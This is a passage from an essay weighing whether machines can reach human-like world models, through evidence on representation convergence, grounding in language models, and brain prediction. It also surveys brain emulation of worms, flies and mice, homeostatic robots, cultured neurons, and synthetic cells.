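*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality." The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, pictures and text are two kinds of shadow cast by the same world. If such different networks do end up with similar models, a person's model might be similar too, because people and networks are modelling the same world.

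"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect the representations in different models to become more alike. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Bigger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

They also give a proof for an idealised world. Some networks learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together. With enough data, these networks end up with similarities that equal, apart from a constant,

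log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. Suppose cups appear in 10 percent of scenes, saucers in 5 percent and both in 4 percent. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in only 0.5 percent. The ratio is 8, and its natural logarithm is about 2.1. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, anyone counting events would get the same ratio from either, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on text would learn the same similarities.

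Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and descriptions don't correspond so neatly. They give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech," which is hard to convey in a photograph.

Huh and colleagues tested the idea with 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision network represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption with a language model, then counted how many of the ten matched. Better language models had more matches, but the best score was only 0.16, or fewer than two matches in ten. Chance would give about 0.01. They leave open whether 0.16 is a strong result.

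*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that similarity scores can rise without any real agreement. On some measures, networks with longer lists of activations score higher even if the activations are random. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to score high by luck.

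Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, and finding the score that 95 percent of shuffles stayed below. If that threshold is 0.30 and the real score is 0.40, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.14. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its match with vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when the match was measured over the whole arrangement of pictures and captions, but stayed near 0.85 when it was measured by shared neighbours. Better language models therefore seem to agree more with vision networks about which things are close together, but not about how close they are.

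Even the shared neighbours may reflect only broad categories. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the set of pictures from 1,024 to 15 million, the score between vision networks and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks or pairs of language models, tested the same way, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. In a small set, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle, because nothing is closer. In a large set, it may be a car in the same pose for a vision network, but a caption about the same model of car for a language model.

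When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1 percent of the set as neighbours, agreement between vision and language networks stayed steady as the set grew. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of network share coarse categories but arrange the members of each category differently. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to about 100 to 250 words.

All these networks learned by adjusting weights to reduce an error, and those trained on the same kind of data agreed with each other much more than those trained on different kinds. The data a system learns from seems to strongly affect its model, so a difference between a person's model and a machine's need not come from a process the machine lacks.

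None of these tests involved actions, whose results a world model has to predict. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) says that convergence among models that predict these results is largely unexplored. Two networks could both represent cups as similar to glasses but predict different results from pushing either one.

### Smell, touch and movement

A language model learns about flowers from text, without ever smelling one. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to rate about 4,442 words, using questions that people had already answered. Some questions were about how pleasant or exciting a word is, or how easy its meaning is to picture. Others were about how much people experience what the word refers to through each of six senses, or by moving each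 of five parts of the body.

People disagree with one another on such questions, so Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with a person less than another person did. They compared four models with people on seven questions that didn't concern the senses or movement, making 28 comparisons. They found no evidence that the model did worse than a person in 16 of these, but in only 4 of the 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of the 20 for movement.

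Training on images seemed to help. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. GPT-4 produced all six good results for the senses and movement. It improved on GPT-3.5 most on questions closely related to vision, and how closely a question related to vision accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in its improvement. For Gemini's improvement on PaLM, the figure was 26 percent. GPT-4 also did better on touch, perhaps because how a thing looks reveals a lot about how it would feel. It differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways too, so the images may not be the only reason it improved.

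Xu and colleagues suggest that movement was hardest because people seldom describe their movements in writing and because knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. The second reason fits Seth's emphasis on the body, but even if it is right, the body might not have to be alive. A robot that had carried thousands of cups would have data about movement that no text contains, and researchers could test whether its ratings came closer to people's.

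Newer language models still differ from people in how they ground abstract concepts. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of concepts, and found a large and consistent gap between people and 21 models.

### Colour without sight

People blind from birth have human brains and bodies but no visual data. In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared what 20 such people and two groups of sighted people knew about what animals look like. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed about size, shape and skin texture, but not about colour. If blind people learned about appearance by remembering descriptions, we would expect them to do well on colour, which sighted people found the easiest property to put into words. The blind participants seemed instead to work out an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is and where it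 lives.

In 2021, Kim, Bedny and two colleagues found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow, but reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups expected the same colour more often for two bananas or two stop signs than for two cars. They also gave similar explanations.

Language models can also learn some of the structure of colour from text. Huh and colleagues, following earlier work by Mostafa Abdou and others, found that the distances between colour words in language models are close to those people perceive between colours. They got roughly the same arrangement by counting how often colours appear near each other in photographs.

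A person blind from birth can have a good working model of colour. The model can still have gaps, even though her brain works by the human process, so a similar gap in a machine may be due to missing data. This doesn't show that text alone is enough for a machine, since blind people also have other senses and can ask questions.

### Predicting brain activity

Researchers can also compare networks with brains directly. They record a person's brain activity while she reads sentences, and give the same sentences to a network. They then look for a weighted sum of the network's activations that predicts the response in each part of the brain, and test it on sentences they held back.

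The predictions can't be perfect, because the brain responds a little differently to the same sentence each time. Researchers therefore estimate the most variation any model could predict, called the noise ceiling. If the ceiling is 40 percent of the variation and a network predicts 20 percent, the network has reached half the ceiling.

In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that a network trained to recognise objects predicted about half of the explainable variation (the part not due to noise) in the responses of a high-level visual area in monkeys. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found that the best language models predicted nearly all of the explainable variation in human responses to sentences in some data sets.

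Such scores can be misleading. Brain recordings made a few seconds apart tend to be alike whatever the person is reading, so researchers who train and test on different sentences from the same passage can predict the responses partly from timing. In 2024, Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues re-examined data that Schrimpf's group had used and found that a simple measure of closeness in time predicted the responses better than the language models did when the data were split this way. Gröger and colleagues also cite work showing that using very many activations in a fit can inflate the scores.

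There is better evidence that some of the agreement is real. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) cites a study by Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues, who selected sentences and pictures that different networks represented similarly. The networks predicted brain responses to these better than brain responses to sentences and pictures that they represented differently. This suggests that networks and brains have some information in common, though they may have acquired it in different ways.

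### Learning from people's records

The main weakness in nearly all this evidence is that the machines learned from text people wrote, photographs they took and categories they chose. A language model that groups lemons with plates may have learned this from people's writing about kitchens, so its resemblance to us might be partly copied. Koepke and colleagues say we should expect broad agreement between vision and language networks because their internet data overlap. Huh and colleagues add that developers often try to make AI humanlike, which could cause convergence on human representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

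To remove this problem, researchers would have to train a machine on data that nobody had written, labelled or selected. For example, a robot could explore a house with its own cameras and hands, without any text, and then take the odd-one-out test.

In 2024, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained networks on 200 hours of unlabeled video from a camera on one child's head. The networks learned broad categories of objects, and the best of them performed about 70 percent as well on average as a strong network trained on a large collection of sorted photographs. Although nobody composed the footage, it still depended on where the child chose to look.

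Chess is a cleaner case. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned it by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero had learned Go. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero's activations and found many human chess concepts, such as a threat of checkmate. Lisa Schut and colleagues later found ideas in AlphaZero that don't appear in human games, and four grandmasters got better at the relevant positions after studying examples. So a process quite unlike the way people learn chess produced many human concepts and some new ones. The comparison is limited, though, because people invented the rules of chess and a chessboard is far simpler than an everyday setting such as a kitchen.

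AlphaZero is therefore evidence against the dependence condition for chess. The evidence against it is weaker for the everyday world, because the machines that come closest to us have learned from our records. A defender of the condition could say that these machines still depend on the human process, since people had to go through it to make the records. But if a machine can get a human world model from those records, it still has one, so this version of the condition doesn't imply that machines will always fall short.

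The remaining differences between human and machine representations, especially of movement, would support a stronger version of the claim if they persisted in machines that had plenty of data about movement. So far, researchers have mostly found these differences in machines that had very little of that data.

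## Attempts to build the processes said to be missing

Some researchers are trying to build the human process, or parts of it, instead of training machines on people's records. This is the most direct test of the exclusion condition. If they succeed, the condition is false for that process, but failure could mean either that the condition is true or that the process is very hard to build.

### Reading a program and reading a brain

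Turing's short program for the Manchester computer shows how little we can learn about a system by watching it from outside. It accepted 10¹⁶ different numbers, so trying them all at one per second would take about 300 million years. Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues (2017) defend Turing's Wager in *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager*. In their version, Turing bet that working out the program's calculations would take at least a thousand years, and that the brain would be harder still.

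Getting a machine's program is much easier if we can open the machine. According to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the Manchester computer's store held about 165,000 binary digits. Anyone who could read them all would have the program, and could run a copy on another computer without understanding it.

Thwaites and colleagues agree that measurements inside the brain help by ruling out many possible equations, but they think far too many would remain. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will soon write down equations for a whole mind, but a weaker reason to doubt that anyone could copy a brain. Copying a brain would require equations only for how its parts work, plus measurements of how they fit together.

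*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a copy that matches a brain's outputs because it has the same internal causes and effects, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on a woman's diary might write as she does, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation of her brain would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

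### A worm with 302 neurons

Nobody has a faithful emulation of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which is about a millimetre long, forty years after John White and colleagues published a map of its nervous system. The 1986 map took 15 years of work and shows about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 direct electrical connections.

One reason is that the map shows which neurons connect but not how strongly. Researchers have directly recorded electrical activity from only a few of the worm's neurons, most of which seem to vary their voltage smoothly instead of firing spikes. White's team also combined data from several worms into one map, and up to half the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

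Signals also travel outside the wiring. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that carry messages between cells. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons and measured the effects on others, across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often didn't go where the wiring map implied. Zanichelli and colleagues say no simulation of the worm yet includes neuropeptides.

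Programmers have often filled such gaps with guesses. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* describes an early project that used machine learning to find values for each neuron that would make a simulated worm respond to a poke like a real one. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, copied the worm's wiring and body in more detail. Its simulated neurons could move the body but received no sensory signals from it.

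BAAIWorm, from 2024, does have this feedback. It simulates 136 neurons and 96 muscles. Its designers checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings and adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled that of real worms. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as a real worm does, but it lacks most of a worm's other behaviours.

In the same year, Quilee Simeon and colleagues tried to predict the worm's neural activity without copying its wiring. They trained networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the predictions held up for about 20 time steps of 0.7 seconds each. Doubling the data divided the error by about 1.57. At that rate, thirty times as much data would cut the error about ninefold. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this would take about 8,400 worms and extend the predictions to 180 steps.

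Landgrebe and Smith could fairly say that if the worm's 302 neurons are this hard to model, a human brain's 86 billion are hopeless. But the difficulties with the worm look like a lack of measurements, and 8,400 worms are cheap to keep. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) proposes mapping the worm's molecules as well as the connections between its neurons, and building a model from both maps.

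### A fly brain made of simple parts

Researchers have also mapped the wiring of the fruit fly's much larger brain. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned that map into a working model of about 127,000 neurons. The model includes the number of synapses between each pair of neurons and a prediction of whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. It leaves out nearly everything else, including differences in how individual neurons work.

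Each neuron in the model is a threshold unit like those of McCulloch and Pitts, except that its inputs leak away over time. Suppose each synapse adds 0.3 millivolts per spike and a neuron fires at 7 millivolts above its resting level. Another neuron connected to it by 10 synapses adds 3 millivolts with each spike. Three spikes in quick succession add almost 9 millivolts and make it fire. If the spikes are far apart, the voltage leaks away between them and the neuron doesn't fire.

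To test the model, Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make a fly extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds with, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect, 4 made some flies extend it. So the model was right about 101 of the 106 types. When the researchers shuffled the strengths of the connections in the model, activating the sugar-sensing neurons triggered the feeding response in only 1 of 100 runs. With the correct wiring, it did so in every run.

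Some of the model's mistakes are informative. Its neurons are silent until something activates them, so activating an inhibitory neuron on its own changes nothing. In a real fly, activating one such neuron triggers feeding, perhaps by silencing another neuron that was suppressing feeding. Another neuron that the model got wrong seems to rely on neuropeptides, which were left out.

This is good evidence that a useful model of a brain can omit most of its details. But the model does not learn, and reaching for sugar is a simple response, far simpler than predicting what would happen to a cup.

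In March 2026, Eon Systems, where Shiu works, connected the model to a simulated fly body. In the company's video, the fly rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes Eon's claim to have closed the loop from perception to action for the first time in an emulation of a whole brain. But The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that Eon hadn't released the new part of the work, the link between brain and body. The link matters because the brain scan left out the rest of the fly's body. According to Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario*, Eon couldn't trace the real motor neurons, so it matched signals from the brain to movement patterns in the body model.

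A newer wiring map of a male fly includes the nerve cord, which carries signals between brain and body. By September 2026, people were using it to make virtual flies play video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most didn't run the full loop from sensation to movement. In some, a flexible trained program produced the behavior and the fly's wiring hardly mattered.

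In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and three co-authors showed that lifelike movement can be misleading. They connected the worm's wiring to a simulated fly body and trained a network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. Although worms have no legs, the result walked very much like a fly. *OpenWorm* suggests judging simulated worms partly by a version of Turing's test, but a model could presumably pass such a test without working like the animal internally.

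A process unlike anything in a fly produced a fly's walk, so walking like a fly doesn't require a fly's brain. This counts against the dependence condition, but it is also a problem for anyone who wants to show that they have copied a fly.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse

Researchers have detailed data on only a small part of the mouse brain. In the MICrONS project, they recorded activity in a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watched videos, then mapped the wiring of the same tissue. The map covers a cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* puts the number of recorded neurons at more than 75,000. Researchers can use the two datasets to compare what neurons do with how they connect. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that neurons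 with similar responses to videos tend to be connected, even between different visual areas.

*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025) describes a network that learned to predict how neurons in the mouse visual cortex respond to natural videos. It also predicted their responses to still images and noise patterns, which were unlike its training videos, and needed little data to adapt to a new mouse.

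Landgrebe and Smith hold that models of complex systems fail when the data change in kind, but one model of neurons in the visual system did not fail under such a change. However, it covers only that system, and it learned the neurons' responses without copying their wiring. By Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, it is a simulation and not an emulation.

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that imaging one would cost $200–300 million, and that paying people to correct the tracing would add $7–21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues say that newer AI tools have brought the cost of correction down to about the cost of imaging. A map of a human brain at the same resolution would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte drives. The Decoder reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years,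 which seems optimistic because researchers haven't yet fully emulated a worm's.

### Robots with something to lose

Jaeger and Seth would say that even a perfect copy of a brain's wiring leaves out the body that the brain keeps alive. Engineers have been giving machines something like bodily needs since the 1940s. In 1948, Ross Ashby built the homeostat, which had four linked units, each with a moving needle. If a needle strayed too far, the machine changed its own settings at random until all four needles settled. It kept its variables within bounds without predicting anything, so a need alone isn't enough to produce a world model.

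Newer programs combine needs with learning. In 2014, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed that an agent's reward should be the amount by which an action brings its internal state closer to the ideal. With two internal variables, one way to measure the distance from the ideal is

D = √[(h₁* − h₁)² + (h₂* − h₂)²]

where h₁ and h₂ are the current values and the stars mark the ideal ones. Suppose a robot's battery should be at 80 percent and its motor at 40 degrees. If the battery is at 50 percent and the motor is at 40 degrees, D is 30. Charging raises the battery to 70 percent and warms the motor to 45 degrees, so D falls to 11.2 and the reward is 18.8. If the battery starts at 75 percent, the same charge takes it to 95. D rises from 5 to 15.8, so the reward is −10.8. Charging is good for the robot only when it needs it, much as food is for an animal.

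In 2024, Naoto Yoshida and colleagues trained simulated agents with rewards of this kind, and the agents learned to change their behaviour according to their internal state. Yoshida's team copied how a body regulates itself but not how it produces itself. Jaeger could also object that the programmers chose the ideal values, though natural selection likewise set them for people.

A robot can also learn about its body by moving it. In 2006, Josh Bongard and colleagues built a four-legged robot that tried out movements, compared its sensor readings with the predictions of many possible models of its body, and kept the models that fitted best. This gave it a world model of its own body. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and found a new way to walk, though it couldn't repair the leg.

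Growth can help too. In 2011, Bongard found that simulated robots evolved a reliable walk sooner if they began without legs and gradually grew them than if they had legs from the start. In 2025, Philippe Wyder and colleagues described real robots made of magnetic bars that can join into larger shapes and then add more bars. One robot went downhill faster after adding a bar that it used as a walking stick. But the robots can't make the bars, so they lack organisational closure.

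Taniguchi and colleagues point out that a robot's world model could include signals from inside its body. In 2023, they also found that most work on world models for robots still ran in simulation or used models trained in advance. We therefore have little evidence about what a robot would learn if it had to keep its own physical body working for years.

### Neurons in a dish

Other researchers start with living cells, which already maintain themselves. In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs, an Australian company, grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to the video game Pong. Some electrodes stimulated the neurons to signal where the ball was, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. The neurons received a brief, regular signal after a hit and several seconds of random stimulation after a miss. The free energy principle implies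 that the cells should act to avoid such unpredictable input.

The neurons' Pong rallies got longer over 20-minute sessions, though the neurons remained poor players. Researchers at the company later reported that the neurons improved faster than several standard learning programs given the same small amount of practice. Living neurons may therefore learn from less data, but Pong doesn't require them, since programs with more practice play it far better.

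Kagan's team described the neurons as sentient, by which they meant responsive to sensory input. Fuat Balcı and many co-authors objected in 2023 that the experiment gave no evidence of sentience in the usual sense. The experiment also doesn't settle Seth's question about experience, because nobody knows how to check whether a dish of neurons feels anything.

Companies now sell access to such devices. In 2025, Cortical Labs launched the CL1, a box that costs about $35,000 and keeps human neurons alive on a chip for up to six months. The Swiss company FinalSpark lets researchers run experiments over the internet on small clumps of human neurons.

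### Synthetic cells and frog cells

Biologists have also tried to find out how little a cell needs to live. In 2010, a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States made the complete genome of a bacterium from chemicals and put it into a cell of a related species, which then grew and divided under the new genome's control. In 2016, the institute's researchers produced a cell with only 473 genes, though they didn't know what 149 of them did.

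Both cells have organisational closure, but people made only the genome. The membrane and the first enzymes came from a living cell, so the experiments avoided Hofmeyr's starting problem the same way ordinary cells do.

In 2022, Zane Thornburg and colleagues simulated a full growth cycle of a slightly larger version of the minimal cell, with 493 genes. The simulated cell took about as long to double as the real one. The simulation goes well beyond the simple loops that other researchers had built to answer Rosen, because it is based on measurements of an actual metabolism. Rosen's defenders can still object that it is only a simulation.

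Michael Levin and his colleagues made the first xenobots in 2020. They had a computer search for arrangements of frog skin and heart muscle cells that would move across a dish, and they built the best designs by hand. A year later, they reported that some clusters of frog cells could push loose cells into piles, which grew into new moving clusters. People chose the shapes, but no one programmed the cells or designed what happens inside them.

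### Are these machines?

Turing would probably not have counted a thinking system grown from living cells as a machine. He granted that it might be possible to grow a complete person from a single skin cell, but said that we would not be inclined to call this "constructing a thinking machine." This was one of his reasons for restricting the question of whether machines can think to digital computers.

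The philosopher Daniel Nicholson argued in 2013, much as Jaeger does, that a machine serves its maker or user, while an organism serves itself. By that standard, a xenobot is an organism whose shape someone chose, and the neurons in a CL1 are living things inside a machine.

Levin rejects a sharp line between organisms and machines. In 2021, he and Bongard argued that the contrast relies on an outdated picture of machines as rigid, predictable things that people design from the outside. A robot that learns and grows doesn't fit that picture, nor does a cluster of living cells with a computer-designed shape. *Diverse Intelligence* adds that by setting limits on what could be conscious, we risk underestimating ourselves as well as machines.

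Levin seems right that there are intermediate cases, such as frog cells and neurons in a dish, but they don't help much with the exclusion condition. If "machine" means a digital computer, they don't test the condition. If it means any artefact, they show that people can put a living process to new uses, which is easier than making one from scratch.

### What nobody has built

Zanichelli and colleagues found that, as of 2025, no model of any animal's brain scored well on all their measures. No one had recorded even 90 percent of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time. No one seems to have built a robot that makes all its own working parts, or a cell entirely from non-living parts.

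The best evidence for a lasting obstacle concerns large brains. Zanichelli and colleagues think physical constraints will make it extremely hard to record every neuron in a living mammal's brain. Researchers can take their time mapping a dead brain, but they would then have to infer what each neuron did from its structure and molecules, and they can't yet do this reliably. If they never learn how, Landgrebe and Smith will be right that nobody can emulate a human brain, though the reason will be a limit on measurement.

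The worm is a better test of whether something in the process itself is beyond computers, because researchers could eventually measure nearly everything about it. If a model included the worm's connection strengths and neuropeptides and still failed to behave like a worm, however much the measurements improved, that would be some evidence of a process that computers lack. So far, every model of the worm has left out things known to matter, and these omissions are a simpler explanation for the models' failures.
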